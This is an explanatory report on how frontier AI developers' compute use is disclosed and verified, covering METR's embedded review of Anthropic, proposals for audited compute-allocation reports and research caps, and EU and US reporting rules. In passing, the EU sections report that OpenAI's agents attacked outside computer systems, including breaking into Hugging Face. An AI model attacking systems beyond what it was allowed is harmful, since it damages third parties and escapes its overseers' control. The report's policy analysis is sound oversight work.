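### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's essay also proposed that every frontier developer give evaluators the kind of lasting access an employee has, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had said in September that the outside evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, as well as monitor how it divided its compute.

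An embedded team can watch figures over time instead of relying on a week the company picks. It could see whether safety's share in July was typical, and check from training job records whether Anthropic had kept to the pretraining delay Amodei announced in November. Such answers would give competitors almost no useful information, so Anthropic would have little reason to redact them.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, and METR takes precautions against them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers still target METR. According to METR's *Updates*, they stole a key for using public models in 2026 and probed its systems later that year, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

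Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, and events in the following weeks supported it. Anthropic dropped the compute check and METR could only report that it had, whereas a bank can't cancel part of a supervisor's examination halfway through.

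### How far to trust METR's conclusion

A redacted assessment is still more useful than the evidence left in it, because METR based its conclusion on everything it saw, including material that Anthropic did not allow it to publish. A reader may be right to conclude from the published benchmark results that 1.4 is a better estimate than 2, but that conclusion ignores evidence that METR considered more informative than those results.

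In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". If METR made a similar mistake with the redacted evidence, only METR and Anthropic could notice it.

That earlier review is also good evidence of METR's independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said that the report did not adequately support this and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. METR criticised Anthropic again in November. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and concluded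 that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The public report omitted a hedge that could not have taught competitors anything about training models. Readers learned of it because METR had read both versions and Anthropic let it quote the private one. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

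This criticism is better evidence of the review's independence than the main finding is. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and an outside report that its models were improving twice as fast was unlikely to put off investors. The finding also supported Amodei's warning that AI was speeding up its own development.

METR has no obvious financial reason to please Anthropic. It relies on donations, took no payment for the assessment and, according to its updates, secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Personal ties are harder to dismiss. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the November team had discussed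 a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

METR depends on companies mainly for access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. Donations can't remove that pressure, because METR can't assess internal compute figures unless a company agrees to share them.

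## A proposal for audited public reports on compute allocation

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wants compute checks like the one Anthropic dropped to become routine. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures". Every frontier developer would regularly report how it uses its compute, and an outside auditor would check the report. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) explained in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how a company could produce such a report.

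All three want to slow AI development down, or "pace" it. They have some support inside the industry. In an open letter from the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Dean and Larsen would prefer to cap the share of compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated, in a repost of the proposal on the project's blog, that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very quickly, by a year.

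Nobody can enforce such a cap without knowing the share, so the reports have to come first. A company could also publish them without accepting any cap. Lifland rates confidence in the argument as "medium", and Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

### From job logs to published shares

The first step is a database of every job that runs on the company's chips, with the GPU-hours each one used. For research jobs, the database also records the employee responsible, the kind of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It links each research job to any AI agent that started it and to any jobs and agents it started. With those links, a company could count AI-led research with or without the experiments that agents launch, which Anthropic's single percentage doesn't allow.

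When a customer uses a model, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used in training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has "zero data retention" terms, under which the AI company agrees not to keep prompts and answers.

In the second step, the company converts all its chip time into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgement. It also estimates how much compute sat idle because chips were spares, out of service or in new racks not yet in use. Without the idle time, the account would fall short of the number of chips multiplied by the hours.

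A job counts as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This covers experimenting with algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training better models, and running models inside the company for any of those purposes.

Dean and Larsen give two example accounts, one for a company at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down. The middle column of the table shows the first account in GPU-hours over two weeks for a hypothetical company with 1 million H100-equivalents.

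| Use of compute | Full speed | Million GPU-hours in two weeks | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 64 | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 7 | 1% |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4% | 13 | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 215 | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 13 | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 24 | 7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **336** | **100%** |

Dean and Larsen define customer use that feeds training as part of serving customers, but their first account adds up to 100 percent only if the 2 percent for this use is counted on top of the 19 percent for serving customers. They also add this use to capabilities research, for a combined 66 percent in the first account and 20 percent in the second. (The 1 percent in the last column is the difference between that 20 percent and the 19 percent for capabilities research.) Misreading this would change a company's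 customer share by two points, so a real report would need to be clearer about whether that share includes customer use that feeds training.

In the first account, other research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or 5.9 percent. Anthropic's figure for safety work in July was almost the same, though the company may have defined safety work differently.

Publishing the whole account, rather than a safety share alone, lets readers see where extra safety compute came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take this compute from either customers or capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models, while taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates unchanged. Which source harms customers less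 depends on how much they would gain once the most dangerous period of development is over. In Gan's baseline, moving compute early from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent. The 25 percent is an assumption, so the result is useful for comparing policies but not as a forecast.

In the third step, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research.

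Two weeks is a short interval for corporate reports, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries about how much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. That worry is reasonable, because in one quarter the hypothetical company's capabilities research would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-6 Astra.

### The auditor's job

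In the fourth step, a third party verifies the report. Lifland divides this into two tasks: checking that the compute the auditors can see is used as the company says, and checking that the company uses no other compute. The first task requires the logs behind the percentages, and the second requires a trustworthy inventory of the company's compute. The auditor would therefore see which researcher ran which experiment, on what data and for how long, while the public would see a single figure for all capabilities research.

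*Verification of frontier AI* (2025), from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

A fixed report format would also spare the auditor a lot of negotiation. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR prepared its May 2026 report on risks at AI companies. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, and lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the companies' answers. METR could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". With a standing report, the companies and the auditor would agree on the questions once. But an auditor who only fills in six categories may miss a danger that none of them covers.

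Cotra's ideal is much more radical. Outsiders would see nearly everything that a company's own researchers see, apart from model weights, customers' data and a few other protected items. Cotra admits that this would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. Publishing six percentages would harm a company very little by comparison.

Lifland treats the audit as essential. Ideally the allocations would also be public, but Lifland writes that "this isn't as necessary" and that strictly only "verified compute allocation" is required. That seems right if the only aim is to enforce a cap. The auditor could tell a regulator, or the world, that a company had stayed below 15 percent, and nobody else would need to see the other shares.

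Larsen and Dean favor publication because competitors and the public could then believe a company that says it has slowed down. They hope this would start a "race to the top" in which others follow. A bare "yes" from the auditor might be enough for a competitor that trusts the auditor. That answer would be less useful to people deciding whether 15 percent is the right limit, or whether to have a limit at all, because they would want to know what companies do now.

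### What a rival could work out

The report contains no totals, but a rival can supply its own estimate of the inventory. If it knows that the company has 1 million H100-equivalents, it can calculate how much chip time went to capabilities research in two weeks:

0.64 × 1,000,000 chips × 336 hours ≈ 215 million GPU-hours

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This total is probably somewhat too high, since experiments use chips less efficiently.

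A rival could not tell from the total FLOP whether the compute went to one large training run, ten thousand small experiments or many AI agents writing code. It also could not calculate any model's efficiency, because the total would not be broken down by model.

OpenAI is a useful example for judging the gain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the company's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a rival had guessed that OpenAI used between 40 and 70 percent of that capacity for capabilities research. The rival's estimate of the compute used for this research over two weeks would range from 2.4 to 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of three. If OpenAI published a share of 64 percent, the range would narrow to between 3.8 and 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 1.75.

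Only another frontier developer could do much with that improvement. Google or Anthropic might use it to decide whether to move more of its own chips into research.

The customer share may be worth more to competitors than the research share. Serving customers takes 21 percent of the compute in the first account, including the use that feeds training. For the hypothetical company, that is about 71 million GPU-hours in two weeks, which would cost between $106 million and $212 million at the rental prices used earlier. A competitor that also knew the company's revenue could estimate its profit margin and see every two weeks whether demand was growing. Investors, who would normally wait for the quarterly results, would want the same information.

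A series of reports also reveals more than a single report. If the capabilities share rose by six points for eight weeks, the extra compute would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a sizeable new model. A rival might guess that a release was coming, though it could be wrong. A company can also make room for a training run by stopping experiments, without changing the share. Publishing quarterly averages would make such changes harder to detect, and the auditor could still use the two-week figures.

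The conversion ratios also reveal a little information, because a company that publishes a ratio for a chip confirms that it uses that chip. For an American developer this is mostly known already, but a Chinese developer might be giving evidence to the officials who enforce US export controls.

If every large developer published its allocation, the Chinese government would learn about the American industry as a whole. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If American companies moved from the first example account to the second while Chinese companies kept 66 percent for capabilities, the advantage in capabilities research would fall to about 2.7 to one. China might take such reports as a sign of good faith or as an invitation to catch up. Either way, it couldn't do much in response in the short run, because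 its main constraint is the supply of chips.

### The error estimate

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have strong incentives to evade it. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent despite those incentives.

If this margin means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a reported 64 percent for capabilities research would mean between 58 and 70 percent, which is accurate enough for almost any public argument. But a reported 4 percent for other research could mean anything from zero to 10 percent. Many readers will look at that figure first, to see how much a company does for safety.

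The margin also matters for a cap. A company that reported using 15 percent, the most the cap allows, could really be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent over the cap. For the hypothetical company, the extra six points are 60,000 chips. In two weeks they would perform about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimate for all of GPT-4's training. In a year they would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁶, most of the compute needed to train a GPT-6 Astra. An audit with this margin could therefore show that a company had made a drastic cut, but it couldn't rule out one secret large model a year.

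### The line between safety and capabilities

The 30 project descriptions are meant to help readers catch capabilities research that the company has classified as something else. The company would draw the projects at random from its non-capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection in proportion to its compute, so that a very big project would almost always appear. If a tenth of that compute belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. If a twentieth did, the chance would be 79 percent for one report and 95 percent over two. These odds assume that the descriptions are accurate and that a reader can recognise a capabilities project from one, which may be difficult when each is a single paragraph written by the company.

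Publishing the descriptions should do the company little commercial harm, since the projects are supposed to have almost no effect on capabilities. Other developers might learn a useful safety method from the descriptions.

Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research and that many cases are borderline. They think this is tolerable as long as no permitted research can improve capabilities very much. Their broad rule overcounts capabilities research, which is the right way to err for a cap but makes the report a poor guide to a company's safety effort. A method that makes a model both more honest and more useful would count wholly as capabilities research, so a company doing a lot of such work would seem to neglect safety.

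Westover and Sheffield want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would agree on how it applies, even when they disagree about whether a project helps capabilities. They would ignore activities that need little compute. If narrow safety work or product development proved too hard to separate, they suggest counting it in the capabilities total. That would make an auditor's job easier, but the public would learn even less about safety research.

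### Customers' private data

The auditor can examine a research job more easily than a customer's job. If a customer has zero-data-retention terms, the auditor has no transcript to read, and can confirm from the logs how many tokens the account used and how much chip time they took, but not what the customer was doing. Banks and hospitals have good reasons for such terms, and a rule abolishing them for a compute audit would be hard to defend.

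The problem grows as serving customers takes a larger share of compute. In the slowed-down account, that share is 51 percent. If a third of it were under zero-data-retention terms, the auditor could not read the content behind 17 percent of the company's compute, nearly as much as the company reports for capabilities research.

### Replies from companies and critics

Leicht thinks limits on compute are popular because they are "easy to measure and easy to agree to", but considers them fairly easy to game. A dishonest company could put work in the wrong category or fail to report some of its compute. Dean and Larsen devote a long supplement to such loopholes. They agree with Leicht that the limits can be gamed, but disagree about whether better auditing can fix this.

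Leicht also reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to serving users, and adds that cynics might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. The share of compute a company gives to research can fall because the company is showing restraint or because it is short of good ideas, and the published report would look the same either way.

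Among frontier developers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come closest to replying. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles, among them auditing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Lifland and Amodei disagree about caps on research compute, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei sees more promise in blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also favours a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

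The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger likewise prefers to restrict the use of new models inside companies. In their reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as deployment delays or slightly better, and would like both.

This is a disagreement about what to restrict, and most of the case for an audit still holds. To enforce a waiting period, someone has to confirm that no job inside the company is using the new model for research, and Lifland argues that this requires the same logs and inventory. It doesn't require publishing the shares, so Amodei could accept the whole audit and still see no reason to tell competitors how Anthropic divides its chips.

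### Misreporting and legal liability

A company should face consequences for a false report. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the report into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial disclosures or to a regulation with serious penalties. They accept that executives might still lie or be misled by their staff. But they expect a chief executive and board who are answerable for the figures to order thorough internal checks. This is plausible, since companies already do this for their accounts.

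Another advantage of financial filings is that the US Securities and Exchange Commission reads them and can ask a company for more information before it sells shares. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, urged it to do so with Anthropic. They found that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that the filing did not show how much Anthropic paid each of them. As of 3 November, the filing also did not include Anthropic's contracts for buying compute from them. So even the form of reporting with the strongest liability left large gaps about compute. Filings also exist to protect investors, who may care a lot about the customer share but very little about the 4 percent for other research.

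Outside auditing of AI companies is only beginning. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed under a White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Their audits need not cover compute records. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Funding the auditors is another difficulty. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of AI tokens, covered by credits that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had paid for.

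On 8 December 2026, a California senator introduced a bill that would make part of the proposal law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that the largest developers would have to publish their compute allocations and keep the share used for research below a percentage that the bill does not yet specify. The cap would start on 1 April 2027, but independent verification of the reports would not start until 1 October 2028, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations, so two companies' shares might not be comparable. Developers that broke the law could be fined up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of a violation, but would face no criminal penalties. For the first 18 months of the cap, the bill would require only publication,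 although Lifland had earlier called verification necessary and publication optional.

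## The European Union: compute figures for the regulator

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to record the compute and energy they used to train a model and to give that record to the AI Office on request. They need not publish either figure, whereas California's bill would start with publication and add checks later. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which alone enforces these rules.

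### Notification before training

The duties fall on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. As a rough test, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3 would have qualified. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission.

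Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, using 200,000 H100s for 88 days at 40 percent utilisation. Under the Commission's guidelines it can calculate the total from chip time:

200,000 × (7.6 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Article 52 of the Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass the threshold. Companies reserve chips well before a big run, so the Commission expects them to estimate its compute before pretraining starts. The notification should give the total to two significant figures, here 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and explain how the developer arrived at it. The AI Office could therefore hear of this run about three months before it finished, and even longer before any competitor saw the model.

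The estimate is given to two significant figures but only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's own judgement, so the true total could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is still much narrower than outsiders' range for GPT-6 Astra. The margin matters more near the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to notify, though the model may take up to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The developer must still keep monitoring its compute and notify if the total later passes the threshold.

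The count also became narrower during drafting. The Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models for distillation, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) supported. The final guidelines leave that compute out. A developer can train an expensive teacher, keep it inside the company and report only the compute used to train the student, plus whatever the teacher used to generate private training text.

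The teacher model may need its own notification. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they never release. A company could reply that the Act's definition exempts models used for research before they reach the market.

### The documentation form

Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation under Article 53 of the Act, and Annex XI lists what it must contain. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide drafted by independent experts, contains a form for this documentation. Ticks beside each entry show whether it is for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build products on the model.

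The table fills in every compute and energy entry for the hypothetical model, with two related entries at the bottom. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as in Epoch AI's estimates, and 8 trillion total parameters.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 90 days; 20 million H100-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing |
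| How the developer measured training compute | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Training energy | 590,000 MWh | 590,000 MWh | Nothing |
| How the developer measured energy | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Compute to write 100,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Nothing |
| Task and chips used for that test | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Total parameters | 8.0 trillion | More than 1 trillion | More than 1 trillion |
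| Amount of training data | 100 trillion tokens, to two figures | 100 trillion tokens, to one figure | Nothing |

The public receives none of this. Signatories promise to publish contact details so that the AI Office and companies building on the model can request the documentation. The code also encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation itself. The Act requires a public summary of the content used for training, but not of the compute.

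The AI Office can work out a good deal more than the form lists. For example, dividing 20 million chip-days by 90 days gives a cluster size of roughly 220,000 chips, close to the true 200,000. With the parameters, tokens and total FLOP for every leading model, the Office could also compare the developers' efficiency, which is probably what they would least like a rival to see.

National authorities get a deliberately vaguer FLOP figure. An entry of 10²⁶ could stand for any value within a factor of ten. The other entries remove most of that uncertainty, which whoever decided to round the total seems not to have noticed. At two operations per active parameter for each token written, the test result of 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for 100,000 tokens implies 1 trillion active parameters. The 6ND rule then recovers the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an error of at most about 50 percent because the training token count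 has only one significant figure. The energy entry gives much the same answer, since 590,000 MWh at 1.4 kilowatts per chip is 420 million GPU-hours.

National authorities may never see the whole form. They must request information through the AI Office, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the entries that are strictly necessary. The AI Office's own requests have the same limits. A developer must have the documentation ready when it puts the model on the EU market and keep each version for ten years after that, but it does not have to submit the documentation until asked.

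The form has no entry for how many chips a company owns or how it divides them. An official who knew the training compute of every Claude model still could not check Anthropic's claim that 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety. The AI Office may request more information if its work requires it, so this gap may not be permanent.

Secrecy is hardest to defend for the energy entry. Companies that build on a model might want the figure for their own environmental reports, and it reveals little about the model's design. Readers could use it to estimate training compute, as the national authorities' copy shows, but rounding the published figure to the nearest power of ten would avoid most of that problem.

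### Confidentiality

Officials who receive the figures must keep them secret. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade-secrets directive, which include exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities must also protect the data against cyberattacks (Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The article allows confidential information, including the figures, to be exchanged with regulators outside the EU (DATUREX's *Art. 78 AI Act*).

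A company cannot make something a trade secret just by saying so. Margoni and King (2026) describe secrecy under the Act as a conditional right that an authority can review and weigh against transparency. German courts already weigh secrecy in a similar way in competition cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2024 decision in which the Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing a secret was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". Under a test like that, a developer could easily justify withholding the compute figure for a run it has not started, but OpenAI would have more trouble showing that disclosing GPT-4's total could still cause harm.

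The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works in cases that could end in a fine. The Commission may tell a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version of the document and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission finds that a passage is not secret, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, with at least another week's notice.

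Anthropic made the final decision on redactions in METR's assessment, whereas the Commission decides in a proceeding under the regulation, subject to review by the courts. This procedure starts only once the Commission opens a case, so journalists and scientists cannot use it to request a developer's FLOP total when no case is open.

The regulation also gives people outside the Commission access to developers' documents. A developer facing a fine may need to see evidence that the Commission collected from its competitors. It gets redacted copies, while outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally read the full documents. They may not pass the contents on to their client. If they go to work for the client or a competitor at any time up to three years after the investigation, they must say so and confirm that they no longer have the documents, though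 they will still remember some of what they read.

### The list of notified models

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list need not contain compute figures, but for most models, being listed would show that training had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The list would also settle many of the borderline cases that Epoch AI could not.

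Developers notify the Commission before training, so if it listed a model immediately, competitors would learn that a large run was about to start. The Commission could reasonably wait until the model's release. After that, secrecy is a weak reason not to list it, since hardly anybody doubts that a leading model of 2026 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The Commission does not seem to have published the list by early December 2026, although it has had the power to classify models since August 2025. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, it declined even to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

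A developer whose model passes the threshold may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission gives its reasons to the developer, but without a published list, outsiders cannot see how it handles these exceptions. A list would at least let them notice that an obviously large model was missing and ask why.

### Enforcement since August 2026

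The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. They added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026) explains, but did not change the wording of Article 52.

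The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler infers that the Office expects companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and drafted their documentation. Companies can hardly check this without calculating training compute.

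Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI's o3 is one of these models, so the AI Office may have to wait more than two years after o3's release for its compute figure, which Epoch AI could not estimate.

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one with the documentation form. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Companies outside the code must still record their compute because the Act requires it. They must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may get more requests for information.

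### An informed regulator and an uninformed public

The design's greatest strength is that it produces real figures without relying on developers' goodwill, which Anthropic's and DeepSeek's disclosures depended on. The Act requires every large developer selling in Europe to fill in the same entries. Developers lose very little, because officials can see a total with a permitted error of 30 percent while rivals still have to guess.

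The AI Office still has to know whether the figures are true. It can check them against each other, as outsiders did with DeepSeek's, but a company could pass that check by inventing a consistent set. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, examines how a regulator might verify declared training runs and detect undeclared ones. The form has only a short description of the method, whereas Casper and his co-authors want developers to submit an account that lists each activity, the calculation behind it and the reason for leaving anything out.

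Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that even with full access, the Office would rely partly on companies' own definitions, such as what counts as "safe" or when testing is finished. This objection applies less to compute than to most of what the Office oversees, because the Commission has written its own rules for counting FLOP.

The public has less access to these figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should already have a form ready to send to the AI Office with a rounded training compute total for each model they have put on the EU market since August 2025. Our World in Data appealed for this total, but scientists studying what drives AI progress cannot use it, and voters cannot tell whether the AI Office has ever asked for it.

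There is some reason to want a check on the Office. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). His complaint shows that a regulator with wide powers can still be poorly informed, though a compute record would not have prevented the attack. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a regulator is poorly informed.

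The other drawback is that the figures could leak. Casper and his co-authors acknowledge that sending sensitive data to regulators creates a security risk. Under the Act, those who might see the data include the AI Office, authorities in 27 countries, independent experts, outside lawyers and some foreign regulators. The national authorities may be the weakest point. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission who their single point of contact was.

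One old FLOP total would be of little use to a thief. The notifications would be more valuable because they describe runs that have not happened yet, and a collection of completed forms would show how every leading developer balances parameters, data and compute. The request-only rule limits this danger, since figures that stay with the developer cannot leak from the regulator, but it also means that officials may not have a figure when they need it.

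The danger also decreases as a figure gets older, as it has for GPT-4's total, but the code sets no date for making any of the documentation public.

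## The United States: confidential federal reports and redacted state filings

The United States had a confidential reporting system before Europe's took effect. From October 2023 an executive order required the largest AI developers to report to the Commerce Department, under a law that kept their answers secret. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three states have since passed laws on safety plans and incidents, but none requires developers to publish their training compute.

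### Who had to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models good enough at dangerous tasks, such as designing weapons, to threaten national security. These companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

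Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order's reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any cluster in a single data centre that had fast links between its machines and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit precision, and the order did not specify which precision to use. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

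Training compute determined who had to report, but the order did not list the total as something to report. A company could have told Commerce that it was planning a run above 10²⁶ without saying how large, unless an official asked. The European form asks for the training total to two significant figures, which is the information a competitor would most like to have. It does not ask about the inventory, which American officials were going to get and which would be most useful to a saboteur.

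OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so cloud companies would probably have filed most reports on the clusters these two developers use. The order also required Commerce to propose a rule making cloud companies report any foreign customer that used their machines for a very large training run. The report would have named the customer and confirmed that the run existed. If the developer had no American presence, this report might have been the only federal record of the run.

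### A defence law and a quarterly timetable

Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president demand information and inspect company records, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

Commerce explained in the Federal Register (2024) why this covered AI. It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI models and would need the most capable ones to keep up with other countries. The government therefore had to know how many companies could build such models and whether the models were reliable. This reasoning fits compute fairly well, because how many companies have enough hardware is an ordinary question about industrial capacity. It is harder to apply to a test of whether a model can copy itself, although Commerce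 argued that the defence industry also had to prepare for enemies using AI.

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent timetable. Every quarter, a company would email Commerce about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it planned for the next six months. Commerce would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

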